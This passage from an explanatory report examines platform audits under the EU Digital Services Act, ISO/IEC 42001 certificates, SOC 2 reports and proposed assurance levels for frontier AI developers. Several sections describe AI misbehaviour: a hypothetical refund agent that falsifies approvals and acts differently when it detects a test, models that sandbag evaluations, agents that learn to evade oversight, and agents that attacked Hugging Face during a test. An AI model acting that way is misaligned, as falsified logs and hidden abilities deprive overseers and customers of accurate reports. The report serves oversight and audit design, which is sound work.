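Two of those conclusions were negative, and Albert reports that no other auditor in the first round gave a negative conclusion on the systemic-risk duties. FTI found basic gaps in how X had analysed the effect of its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X told FTI that it had assessed its data-related risks separately, but never produced the assessment. FTI also criticised X's treatment of a policy called "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer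 people. X had counted the policy only as a safeguard, but FTI expected it to also consider whether leaving the posts up created risks. FTI gave no conclusion on the duty to keep supporting documents, because it could not verify that X had kept them.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law meant, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. Albert finds this a weak excuse, because much of what FTI wanted was analysis that X could have done without knowing how the Commission would rule.

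X hired BDO for the second round. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an association of large accounting firms that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group had published guidance advising auditors, in many cases, to withhold a conclusion on any duty the Commission is investigating, and BDO followed it. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2025) dates BDO's audit to 1 September 2025, about a year after FTI's. BDO repeated none of FTI's negative findings, so a reader who compared only the two sets of conclusions might think X had fixed the problems.

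X's change of auditor was legal, and some other EU audit rules require companies to rotate their auditors. AliExpress changed auditors too. The timing does not prove that X dropped FTI for being critical. Under gatekeeper theory, an auditor should be willing to lose a client over an honest opinion to protect its reputation. Yet after FTI's unfavourable opinion, X moved to a firm whose published guidance made another one unlikely. FTI's audit was more critical, but Albert warns that it too reduced the problem largely to documentation and internal controls.

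The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties and left the systemic-risk case open. In 2026 it accepted X's plan to correct the breaches. The Commission says that under the plan, an outside auditor will assess the changes and X must fully implement any recommendations, so X cannot decline them as it did in 2024. The Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, still considered X's audit measures insufficient.

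### Many negative opinions, few of them on systemic risk

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services in the second round of audits. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion, but only 6% of the conclusions on individual duties were negative, down from 11% a year earlier.

As with New York's impact ratios, the two figures are compatible, because failing a single duty usually makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with 65 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each would fail at least one about 98% of the time. The overall opinions are also inconsistent with one another. X failed no individual duty in the second round but received a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, while Facebook and Instagram, in the same position, received no overall opinion.

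The conclusions on particular duties are more informative. The table compares the duty that platforms failed most often with three duties on systemic risk.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported, and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
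| Consider how recommender systems, moderation and advertising affect those risks | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

The failures auditors report probably reflect what they can measure, though platforms may really be better at managing threats to elections than at sending notifications on time. Auditors can check the time stamp on a late notification or see that an appeal notice is missing from a page. In their comments on systemic risk, they mostly asked for more formal documentation, especially about new products. KPMG attributes the high number of comments to the "broad and subjective interpretation" these duties allow, and says auditors need more guidance.

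KPMG describes steady improvement over the year. Some of the improvement is probably real, but KPMG's percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. When an auditor withholds a conclusion that would have been negative, the percentages improve even if the platform has changed nothing. For recommender systems, negative conclusions fell to zero. These duties require platforms to explain the main factors behind recommendations and to offer users some choice, so the result does not mean that anyone examined what the systems recommended.

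### Testing what an algorithm does

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors handled the same three duties concerning algorithms in four first-round reports. EY wrote the reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG wrote the one on TikTok.

One duty is to let users change how the platform chooses their recommendations. For YouTube, EY compared the recommendations before and after changing the settings. For Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that the setting existed and was easy to reach. KPMG reported that it could not tell whether TikTok's setting had worked throughout the year, because it lacked the evidence to assess every change to the system. Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted such limits, while the other platforms passed with evidence that was no stronger.

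Another duty forbids platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. In the Facebook audit, reasonable certainty meant the age the user had given, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 30 counted as an adult. EY wrote that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy" but published no error rate. The remaining duty bans using sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation, to target advertisements. EY noted that Meta's contracts made advertisers responsible for the data they used, while KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked forbidden keywords. Neither method would detect an algorithm that inferred a user's illness from the videos she watched.

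Solarova and colleagues propose testing platforms with simulated users. An auditor could create one set of accounts aged 14 to 17 and another aged 18 to 25, give both the same interests, and have software use each account for up to an hour a day for 20 days. If the younger accounts did not see significantly fewer personalised advertisements, the researchers would conclude that the platform was profiling teenagers. That conclusion would be premature, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. They acknowledge that simulated users behave less naturally than people and that earlier audits of this kind have proved hard to replicate. Their own comparison also relies on the public versions of four reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests.

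Even so, a simulated user can catch things that a document review cannot. Solarova and colleagues cite research on the explanations TikTok gives for its recommendations. Some accounts had never posted a comment, but TikTok said it recommended 34% of the videos they saw because they had commented on similar ones. An auditor who checked only that TikTok provides explanations would have passed TikTok. The furniture retailer could test its refund agent the same way, by sending it invented customers who demand money they are not owed and then comparing the agent's log with the payments.

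### The auditors' defence

Accountants have a reasonable answer to some of this criticism. Their professional standard for such work, ISAE 3000, allows a conclusion only where there are suitable criteria, which different practitioners could apply to the same facts with similar results. If EY invented a limit for tolerable risk to an election, Meta could fairly object that a firm it had hired was making law. The EU's audit rules also require platforms to supply their own benchmarks. Holznagel replies that this requirement should cover measurements, not the meaning of the act. He would welcome disagreement between auditors, like that between lower courts before a legal question is settled. A platform's lawyers would worry more about such disagreement, since fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

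Declining to give an opinion is also more honest than giving a positive one on thin evidence. If no auditor can yet provide reasonable assurance about a recommender system, readers are better off knowing that. But this defence is less convincing because the same firms gave positive conclusions on systemic risk, and those conclusions depend heavily on what the recommender systems do.

The case for staying silent during an investigation is weaker. Auditors never see everything, but they can state what they examined and when, even though the Commission may well hold evidence they have not seen. EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully, so access was not the obstacle. Holznagel finds nothing in the act that permits the gaps. Albert suspects that auditors fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

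Conventional audits cover much that simulated users cannot, such as governance, staffing and security, so Solarova and colleagues want to keep them. They may also improve compliance where the criteria are clear. In KPMG's figures, the share of negative conclusions on the duty to give users proper reasons for removing their content fell from 26% to 5% in a year. The first auditors may have prompted companies to fix problems, or the auditing may have become more lenient, and we can't tell which from the published opinions.

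### The third round, and the first chatbot

Platforms began publishing the third round of reports in late November 2026, and some were still missing on 1 December, when Scott and Jahangir (2026) described the published ones in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Auditors now have somewhat firmer criteria for one subject, the protection of minors. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a user's own statement of age is no longer enough. In *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) of KPMG expected the guidelines to shape this round even though they are not binding. Most companies do now compare their practices with them.

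FTI, the auditor that X replaced, has shown that an auditor can contradict a client on a substantive question. Its client Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

Generative AI now appears throughout the platforms' assessments. Google added risks involving unhealthy relationships with chatbots and people who use AI while thinking about suicide. The Commission is investigating X over sexual images that its chatbot, Grok, allegedly made of people without their consent. In its assessment, X acknowledges that AI features make such images easier to produce, but mostly treats them as content that comes from elsewhere. An auditor following the European Contact Group's guidance could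 decline to say whether that is good enough, because the Commission is investigating the matter.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission placed ChatGPT under the same regime. It is the first AI chatbot to come under it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The Commission gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, after which it will owe risk assessments and yearly independent audits (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). But the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, and its 159.1 million search users in the EU account for only part of its use, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. It is unclear how much of the rest an auditor will examine.

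The act's list of systemic risks does not mention a model that deceives its developer or escapes control. It does cover some misbehaviour, since a chatbot that encouraged a suicidal user would come under well-being. But if OpenAI's auditor excludes the design, operation and monitoring of algorithms from its opinion, as EY did for YouTube, the opinion will cover little of ChatGPT.

### An experiment in Gujarat

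X could choose and pay its auditor, and the Commission did not routinely repeat the auditor's tests. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment on industrial pollution that changed all three conditions at once.

The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and send the results to the state regulator. Plants chose and paid their own auditors. Economists worked with the regulator on 473 plants and randomly chose about half to stay under this system. They assigned auditors to the other plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers measured again at a random sample of these plants soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the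 auditors' pay also depended partly on how accurate their readings had been.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in a chimney's smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some firms audited plants under both systems in the same period and reported more truthfully only where the new rules applied, so incompetence cannot explain the difference.

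Emissions in the reformed group then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Those plants had the most to lose from accurate reports, since the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. The reforms together changed both what auditors reported and what the audited companies did, but the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements.

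The EU could copy much of this scheme. If the Commission had assigned auditors, X could not have replaced FTI with a firm of its own choosing. A levy on platforms could pay the fees. Only a few firms have the expertise to audit a service that large, which would limit the Commission's choice. Repeat measurement would be harder to copy. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and show that an auditor's reading was wrong, but there is no equivalent check on a finding that a platform assessed its risks diligently. The Commission could catch an auditor who made up results by rechecking time stamps or rerunning a test with simulated users, but for open-ended duties it would first have to decide what the auditor should measure.

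## What does an AI management certificate prove?

An auditor who cannot measure a risk can still check whether a company has a system for managing it. The certificate that the furniture retailer received from its vendor is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a *management-system standard*, which covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how its products perform. A certificate shows that an outside auditor found a documented process for identifying and treating AI risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that it does not show that any particular AI system is safe, lawful or fair.

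The standard dates from December 2023. Companies adopt it voluntarily, and a certificate typically lasts three years, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

### What the company has to set up

The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), groups its requirements into seven clauses. The table applies them to the retailer's vendor, using invented examples.

| Clause | What the company must do | What the vendor might do |
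|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide which AI work the system covers and whose expectations count | Cover the refund agent and the team that builds it |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility | Name the head of engineering |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and effects on people, and choose controls | List wrongful refunds as a risk and set a limit |
| 7. Support | Provide staff, training and documents | Train engineers in the testing procedure |
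| 8. Operation | Carry out the assessments and controls | Test the agent before each release |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor, audit internally and report to management | Review refund errors every quarter |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and keep improving | Find out why a test missed an error |

The company sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. The vendor might accept wrongful refunds of up to 1% of the total while a competitor accepts 0.01%, and both could hold the certificate. The standard does require a company to consider consequences for individuals and society as well as for itself.

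An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives, on subjects such as roles, data, testing and suppliers. The company compares its own controls with the list and writes a *statement of applicability*, which records the controls it needs and why it included or excluded each one. It may exclude a control it judged unnecessary in its own risk assessment, unless an outside requirement makes that control mandatory.

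The clauses follow a template that ISO also uses for quality management (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how a British logistics firm, TVS SCS UK, first mapped the AI requirements onto its existing management systems. Reusing existing systems saves money and adds AI to procedures that staff already follow. It could also lead a company to treat AI mainly as a security problem, and a security team may protect customers' data well without checking whether the agent's log is accurate.

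### What the certificate covers

A company can seek a certificate for the whole business or for one part of it. However, ISO/IEC 42006, the rulebook for certifiers, requires the certifier to make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the company has assessed its connections to outside services. The vendor therefore could not easily leave out the link between its agent and the retailer's payment system. But the underlying model comes from a developer with its own management system, and the vendor's certificate covers only how the vendor deals with that developer.

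Several large AI companies hold certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, through which customers rent models from several developers. Anthropic announced its own in January 2025, and Microsoft obtained one for Microsoft 365 Copilot the same year. A certificate for a commercial service need not cover how a developer trains its models, tests them for dangerous capabilities or uses them internally, the activities that matter most for loss of control. A buyer has to read the scope statement to find out whether it does. The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so the retailer's lawyer knows which document to request.

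### How much a certification audit examines

Accreditation boards approve certifiers. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from the Indian board, sets out the rules for certifiers' audits. In the first stage, the auditor studies the company's documents. In the second, the auditor checks whether the company has put its AI management system into effect and follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. Shorter audits follow each year until the certificate is due for renewal. Under the rules, a certification audit is "not a legal compliance audit".

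The audit is short. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by the American accounting firm Sensiba, gives the standard audit times. A company with up to ten people working on AI gets between 3.5 and 6.5 auditor days, depending on whether it builds AI, uses it or does both. A company with 126 to 175 gets between 9 and 17.5. Certifiers adjust the figure for complexity, but they start from the number of staff, so a team of eight starts from the same figure whether its agent serves 200 customers or two million.

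Auditors interview staff, watch them work and read a sample of records. Sampling is a good way to check whether staff follow a procedure, but a poor way to find rare misbehaviour. Suppose the refund agent falsifies one in every 200 approvals, and the auditor compares 25 randomly chosen refunds with the supervisors' own records. Her chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − 0.995^25, or about 12%. She would need to check 598 refunds for a 95% chance. The vendor's computers could compare every refund every night, so she would do better to check whether they do.

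The company may also withhold information. Before the audit, the certifier asks which material, such as source code or raw data, the company considers too sensitive to show. The certifier can go ahead without that material if it decides the audit would still be adequate.

The rules on auditors are stricter than those for New York's hiring audits, which require independence but no qualifications. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), requires auditors to have at least four years' work experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and previous audit experience. Certifiers may not advise clients on AI, security, data protection or risk management, or carry out clients' internal audits. But the client still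 chooses and pays the certifier, and one year of work related to AI does not guarantee that an auditor could design a test for deception.

### One control, from wording to evidence

Control A.6.2.4 covers verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and suits its intended use. According to *A.6.2.4*, a summary by the compliance software seller Cyberday, a company must document its testing procedures and specify how and when to use them. *A.6.2.4 AI System Verification Validation*, a guide by another seller, ISMS.online, advises recording every assumption, test and sign-off so that the record remains when staff leave.

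Suppose the vendor's procedure requires 300 scripted conversations with imaginary customers before each release, and the agent passes if it answers correctly in at least 285 of them. The auditor picks three of last year's 12 releases and asks for their test reports. All three show a pass, but one lacks a manager's signature. The auditor records a minor failure, the vendor submits a plan to prevent missing signatures, and the certifier accepts it and issues the certificate.

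The agent could still be falsifying approvals. Perhaps none of the 300 customers gave it a reason to exceed its refund limit, or the testers relied on the agent's own log. The developer may have updated the underlying model a week after the test. The agent may also behave better with scripted customers because it can tell they are not real.

A certification audit can catch some of these problems. If the vendor's procedure had required a test with tempting refunds and the engineers had skipped it, the second stage of the audit could well have revealed the omission. If the vendor had listed false approvals as a risk, the auditor would have had to check that it had chosen the necessary controls. The outcome depends heavily on somebody having thought of the risk beforehand. Auditors can challenge an inadequate risk assessment, but a checklist does little to help them notice missing risks. ISMS.online's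 *AI Audit Checklist* recommends turning each item into a yes-or-no question backed by evidence, which makes audits easier to repeat but also makes flattening more likely.

Other methods assess the AI system itself. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, for assessing an AI application's technical characteristics step by step. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes leaving the auditor's finding unchanged and adding a separate technical diagnosis. In the refund agent's case, a reader could then see that the vendor had followed its testing procedure and that the procedure had missed the problem.

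### SOC 2 reports and accountants' opinions

American software buyers often ask for a SOC 2 report, which follows a standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report is an attestation, not a certification (Langenbucher, *AI Gatekeepers*, 2026). An accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls and, if the company chooses, on its controls over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a single date. A Type 2 report covers how they worked over several months and lists the auditor's tests and any failures.

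A Type 2 report therefore gives the retailer more information than an ISO certificate. But a report limited to security could list no faults even if the agent paid refunds to the wrong people. Processing integrity is much closer to the retailer's concern, because it covers whether a system's processing is accurate and authorised. The retailer's lawyer should ask whether the report includes it, and whether the auditor compared payments with approvals.

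Accounting firms have also begun to sell assurance on AI itself, and Langenbucher cites a report that PwC is furthest along. How much the retailer learns depends on which claim the firm tests. "Fewer than one in 10,000 refunds lacked a supervisor's approval last year" would be far more useful than "We have an AI testing policy". An accountant could check the first claim against payment records without understanding how the model works.

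Some professional guidance for auditors, like most of the guidance for lawyers, is about their own use of AI. In June 2025 Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, issued guidance on using AI to audit company accounts. But in October 2025 the Center for Audit Quality, an American industry body, published a paper on the auditor's role in AI. Accountants can use ISAE 3000 to test a claim about an AI system, as in the platform audits, but they still have to find suitable criteria elsewhere.

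### Who checks a high-risk system in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* before a provider sells a high-risk system. For most stand-alone uses, including hiring, credit and education, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside inspector. The seller of the retailer's applicant-ranking software will therefore declare that its own product complies.

Some other cases involve a *notified body*, an organisation that an EU state has authorised to check products against EU law. Providers of biometric systems must use one unless they have fully applied the relevant European standards. AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows that product's existing procedure, which may involve one. For some systems used by police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisor replaces the notified body. Langenbucher reported in May 2026 that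 EU states were still designating these bodies, and that Germany's TÜV inspection companies were likely candidates.

| Document | Who does the checking | What they check | What the buyer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Accredited certifier | Management of AI within the chosen scope | That the process met the standard |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Accounting firm | The company's controls over several months | The tests and any failures |
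| AI assurance opinion | Usually an accounting firm | A claim the company makes | Whether the evidence supports the claim |
| EU self-assessment | The provider | Its own system against the AI Act | That the provider declares compliance |
| EU notified-body certificate | Authorised outside body | The provider's quality system and technical documents | That an outsider accepted them |

### The unfinished European standards

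The law presumes that a provider that follows a *harmonised standard* meets the matching part of the AI Act. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards at the Commission's request. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes their progress up to April 2026. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, completed its public consultation in January. The drafts on risk management, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, data and bias had not yet reached that stage. To meet a target of late 2026, the organisations decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote at the consultation stage.

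SIST's *Information technology* (2026), a catalogue entry from the Slovenian standards institute, shows that ISO/IEC 42001 has become a European standard. That alone does not give it harmonised status, which some companies may assume it already has. *AI Governance and Assurance Webinar* (2026), from the British certifier BSI, contrasts the organisation-wide ISO standard with the product-focused European draft. BSI's slides called the European document "the first harmonized standard" in March, when it was still a draft and could not yet give anyone the presumption of conformity.

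The European standards could address alignment concerns more directly than a management certificate does. Nannini and colleagues identify two issues specific to agents. Limits on an agent's powers need to be enforced outside the model, as with the separate approval system in the clause the retailer's lawyer could draft. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, may also teach an agent to evade human oversight. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the act. But they also cite a report by the Future Society, a think tank, which found that the technical standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents.

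### Does certification change what companies do?

There is little evidence on the effects of AI management certificates. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models, calls the adoption evidence thin because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. *CORTEX* (2025) cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after companies adopted the standard. Customers may trust a certified company more even if its AI behaves as before, so the gains in reputation and trust are not evidence of improved safety.

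Research on older management standards is more encouraging. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, examined American workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, a standard for health and safety at work. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek a certificate. But even though the standard sets no maximum injury rate, certification was also followed by about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses than the researchers would have expected without it.

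*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. However, the companies chose whether to seek certification, and one might do so because it had just hired a better manager or expected a large new customer. Matching cannot fully remove such differences.

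These results may not carry over to AI. An employer can count injuries to learn whether its new procedures work, but a developer has no count of how often its models conceal their objectives. Its management system could therefore run smoothly for years without the information needed to improve anything.

### When a certifier misses a fraud

A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, made breast implants from cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, its notified body, had assessed the company under the EU's medical-device rules, and the implants carried the CE mark. Langenbucher uses the case to show how unpredictable a certifier's liability can be. A patient argued that TÜV should have made unannounced visits, and that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make such visits, examine individual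 devices or read business records. It left liability to national courts. Germany's highest civil court cleared TÜV, but French courts found it negligent, which opened the way to compensation for thousands of women. The EU has since made unannounced visits compulsory.

One response would be *strict liability*, under which a certifier pays when it approves a faulty system, even if it was careful. Supporters of strict liability for financial gatekeepers argue that it spares courts from deciding how much care was reasonable and gives gatekeepers a strong reason to check thoroughly. Langenbucher rejects it for AI, partly because terms such as fairness and explainability have no settled meaning, so neither certifiers nor their insurers could predict which approvals a court would later find wrong. The public may also read a narrow certificate as approval of the whole product. A certifier usually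 sees only part of the data and the model, so the developer can often prevent harm at lower cost. She expects that certifiers facing strict liability would protect themselves by recommending excessive precautions.

Her point about access is less conclusive than it looks, because a certifier that would have to pay for its mistakes could demand more access, or refuse to certify without it. But strict liability would also make the certifier pay for deception that no known test could have detected, which seems a poor way to build a new profession. The French decisions suggest a middle course, in which certifiers pay only when they have been careless. Courts would then have to decide what a careful AI audit involves, and published methods would make that easier.

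Langenbucher proposes that certifiers publish their general testing standards and methods, and give each client a compact certificate or score that keeps its business details confidential. The retailer could then find out whether a certificate came from tests with tempting refunds or from a review of documents. Langenbucher accepts that disclosure would reduce certifiers' competitive advantage and might lock in immature methods. Developers might also train their models to pass the tests, so certifiers would have to publish the type of test but keep the actual scenarios secret.

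Langenbucher also wants to require accreditation for more AI certifiers and hold them to independence rules like those for notified bodies. She argues that new firms have little reputation to lose and may attract clients by being lenient. Accreditation would keep out the least competent certifiers, but the implant case shows that an accredited body can follow the rules and still miss a fraud. Finally, she proposes that a committee inside the client deal with the certifier, modelled on the board audit committees that protect auditors from pressure by managers. An AI committee would also need members who can explain a failed test to directors and a legal duty to engineers. She admits that people who are both independent and knowledgeable about AI are hard to find.

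### The case for certifying a process

A vendor can hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its agent behaves badly, and critics can fairly object to that. But a certificate for the agent itself would have its own weaknesses. The vendor in the example released 12 versions in a year, so a test of the March version is weak evidence about the one the retailer is using in June. A process for testing every version stays relevant for longer. ISO also could not have written one pass mark for refund agents, translation software and cancer scans.

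A process standard can also make somebody responsible, the feature associated with the broadest gains in the study of diversity programmes. This matters most after something goes wrong. If the retailer complains about false approvals, a certified vendor has to analyse the cause and correct it, and at the next yearly audit the certifier must check how the vendor handles complaints. An uncertified vendor could repay the money without changing anything.

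The retailer can make the certificate more useful by influencing the vendor's AI objectives. Under the standard, a company must consider the requirements of interested parties, such as customers. The retailer could ask the vendor to adopt a maximum number of unapproved refunds as a formal objective. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to determine whether a client has achieved its objectives, so the auditor would then have to ask for the number of unapproved refunds.

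## How deeply can outside auditors examine frontier AI developers?

The furniture retailer can count the refunds its agent paid without approval, but it cannot see how the developer trained the underlying model, what the developer's tests found, or which warnings the developer's managers overruled. Neither can the vendor or the vendor's certifier. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the frontier model that company relies on.

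A paper published in January sets out how outside auditors could examine frontier AI developers. Miles Brundage wrote it with co-authors at his institute, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Some of his co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, and two work for the AI Underwriting Company, so they would benefit if developers took the paper's advice.

### Testing a model, checking a claim and auditing a company

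Suppose a developer says that its models cannot switch off the software that monitors them. An outside tester could give one model a thousand chances to do so and count its attempts. To verify the claim, an outsider would also need to see the developer's evidence, and might repeat the developer's experiment and confirm that customers are using the version of the model that was tested. An auditor of the whole company would also ask which other models it runs, who can turn the monitoring off, and what happened the last time an engineer objected to a release.

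Brundage and colleagues reserve the word "audit" for work that verifies a developer's claims and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still give a false impression of the developer. A developer may use unreleased models internally, with wider permissions than its public product. It may relax a filter the week after the test. It may protect its product well but store the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, where a thief could copy them and run the model without safeguards.

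### Four levels of assurance

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can find | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment; practice that differs from the documents |
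| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internal workings of several systems; samples of logs; records of decisions and incidents | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
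| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of that, plus chips, buildings and tamper-evident logs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests on one system, with its safety filters on and off, and reads the reasoning the model produces before it answers. She relies on what the company tells her for almost everything else. She might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This finding is useful, but it reveals little about the developer's other systems and may soon be out of date.

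An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She repeats a sample of the developer's own tests and uses a statistical signature to confirm that customers are getting the model she examined. She reads the records of release decisions and asks staff how managers really make them. She could then state that the company followed its own release rules for a particular model.

At AAL-3, the auditor stays for years and may examine any system, process or decision. Automated monitoring alerts her to changes in a model's behaviour, and her certification weakens automatically after an important change. Someone other than the developer must pay her. AAL-4 borrows methods from arms control verification. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power.

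Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought early investment might make both possible during 2027. Cost is not the main obstacle to the lower levels. A $1 million audit would cost a company at the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold 0.2% of its annual revenue.

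Most outside assessments in December 2025 fell short even of AAL-1, according to the paper's survey. Evaluators generally had the same access as ordinary customers, and developers often updated a system without letting anyone outside reassess it. A few evaluators had more access. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and the paper counts this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

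METR's access has since grown. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which its staff looked for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a study of whether models could begin operating without permission inside four AI companies. These projects have some features of AAL-2, but each investigates particular dangers rather than a company's whole approach to safety.

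### When the company or the model deceives the auditor

Audits at the lower levels are designed to catch mistakes, not fraud. An AAL-2 auditor who samples 20 release decisions assumes the company has not hidden any others. That may be reasonable when a company has little to gain by cheating, but a developer racing a competitor has a strong incentive to cut corners, and a government that has agreed to limit its AI programme might have one too. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might eventually need AAL-4 audits to check each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

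An auditor can look for a hidden training run by accounting for all of the company's computing power. Suppose its chips could have done 100 units of work last quarter. Its records show 60 units for training, 25 for serving customers and 5 for experiments, and its engineers can prove that another 4 went unused. The remaining 6 units may come from a bookkeeping error or an undisclosed training run. Tamper-evident logs and checks on the chips themselves would help the auditor find out which.

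An honest company can also mislead an auditor if its model *sandbags*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, for instance to avoid triggering a safety restriction. The company would then wrongly report that the model lacked a dangerous ability. Auditors start looking for sandbagging at AAL-2, using access to the model's internal workings, and at AAL-3 they add extensive research on how to interpret those workings.

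The highest level, AAL-4, still protects better against deception by a company than against deception by its model. Auditors can use secure logs to prove which model ran, on which chips and with what data, but not to establish what the model would do in untested situations. Brundage and colleagues accept that an AAL-3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques. AAL-4 mostly adds requirements for hardware, records and inspections, which would not reveal those weaknesses.

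### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate in its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms of their access. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of agents at work, including the models' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

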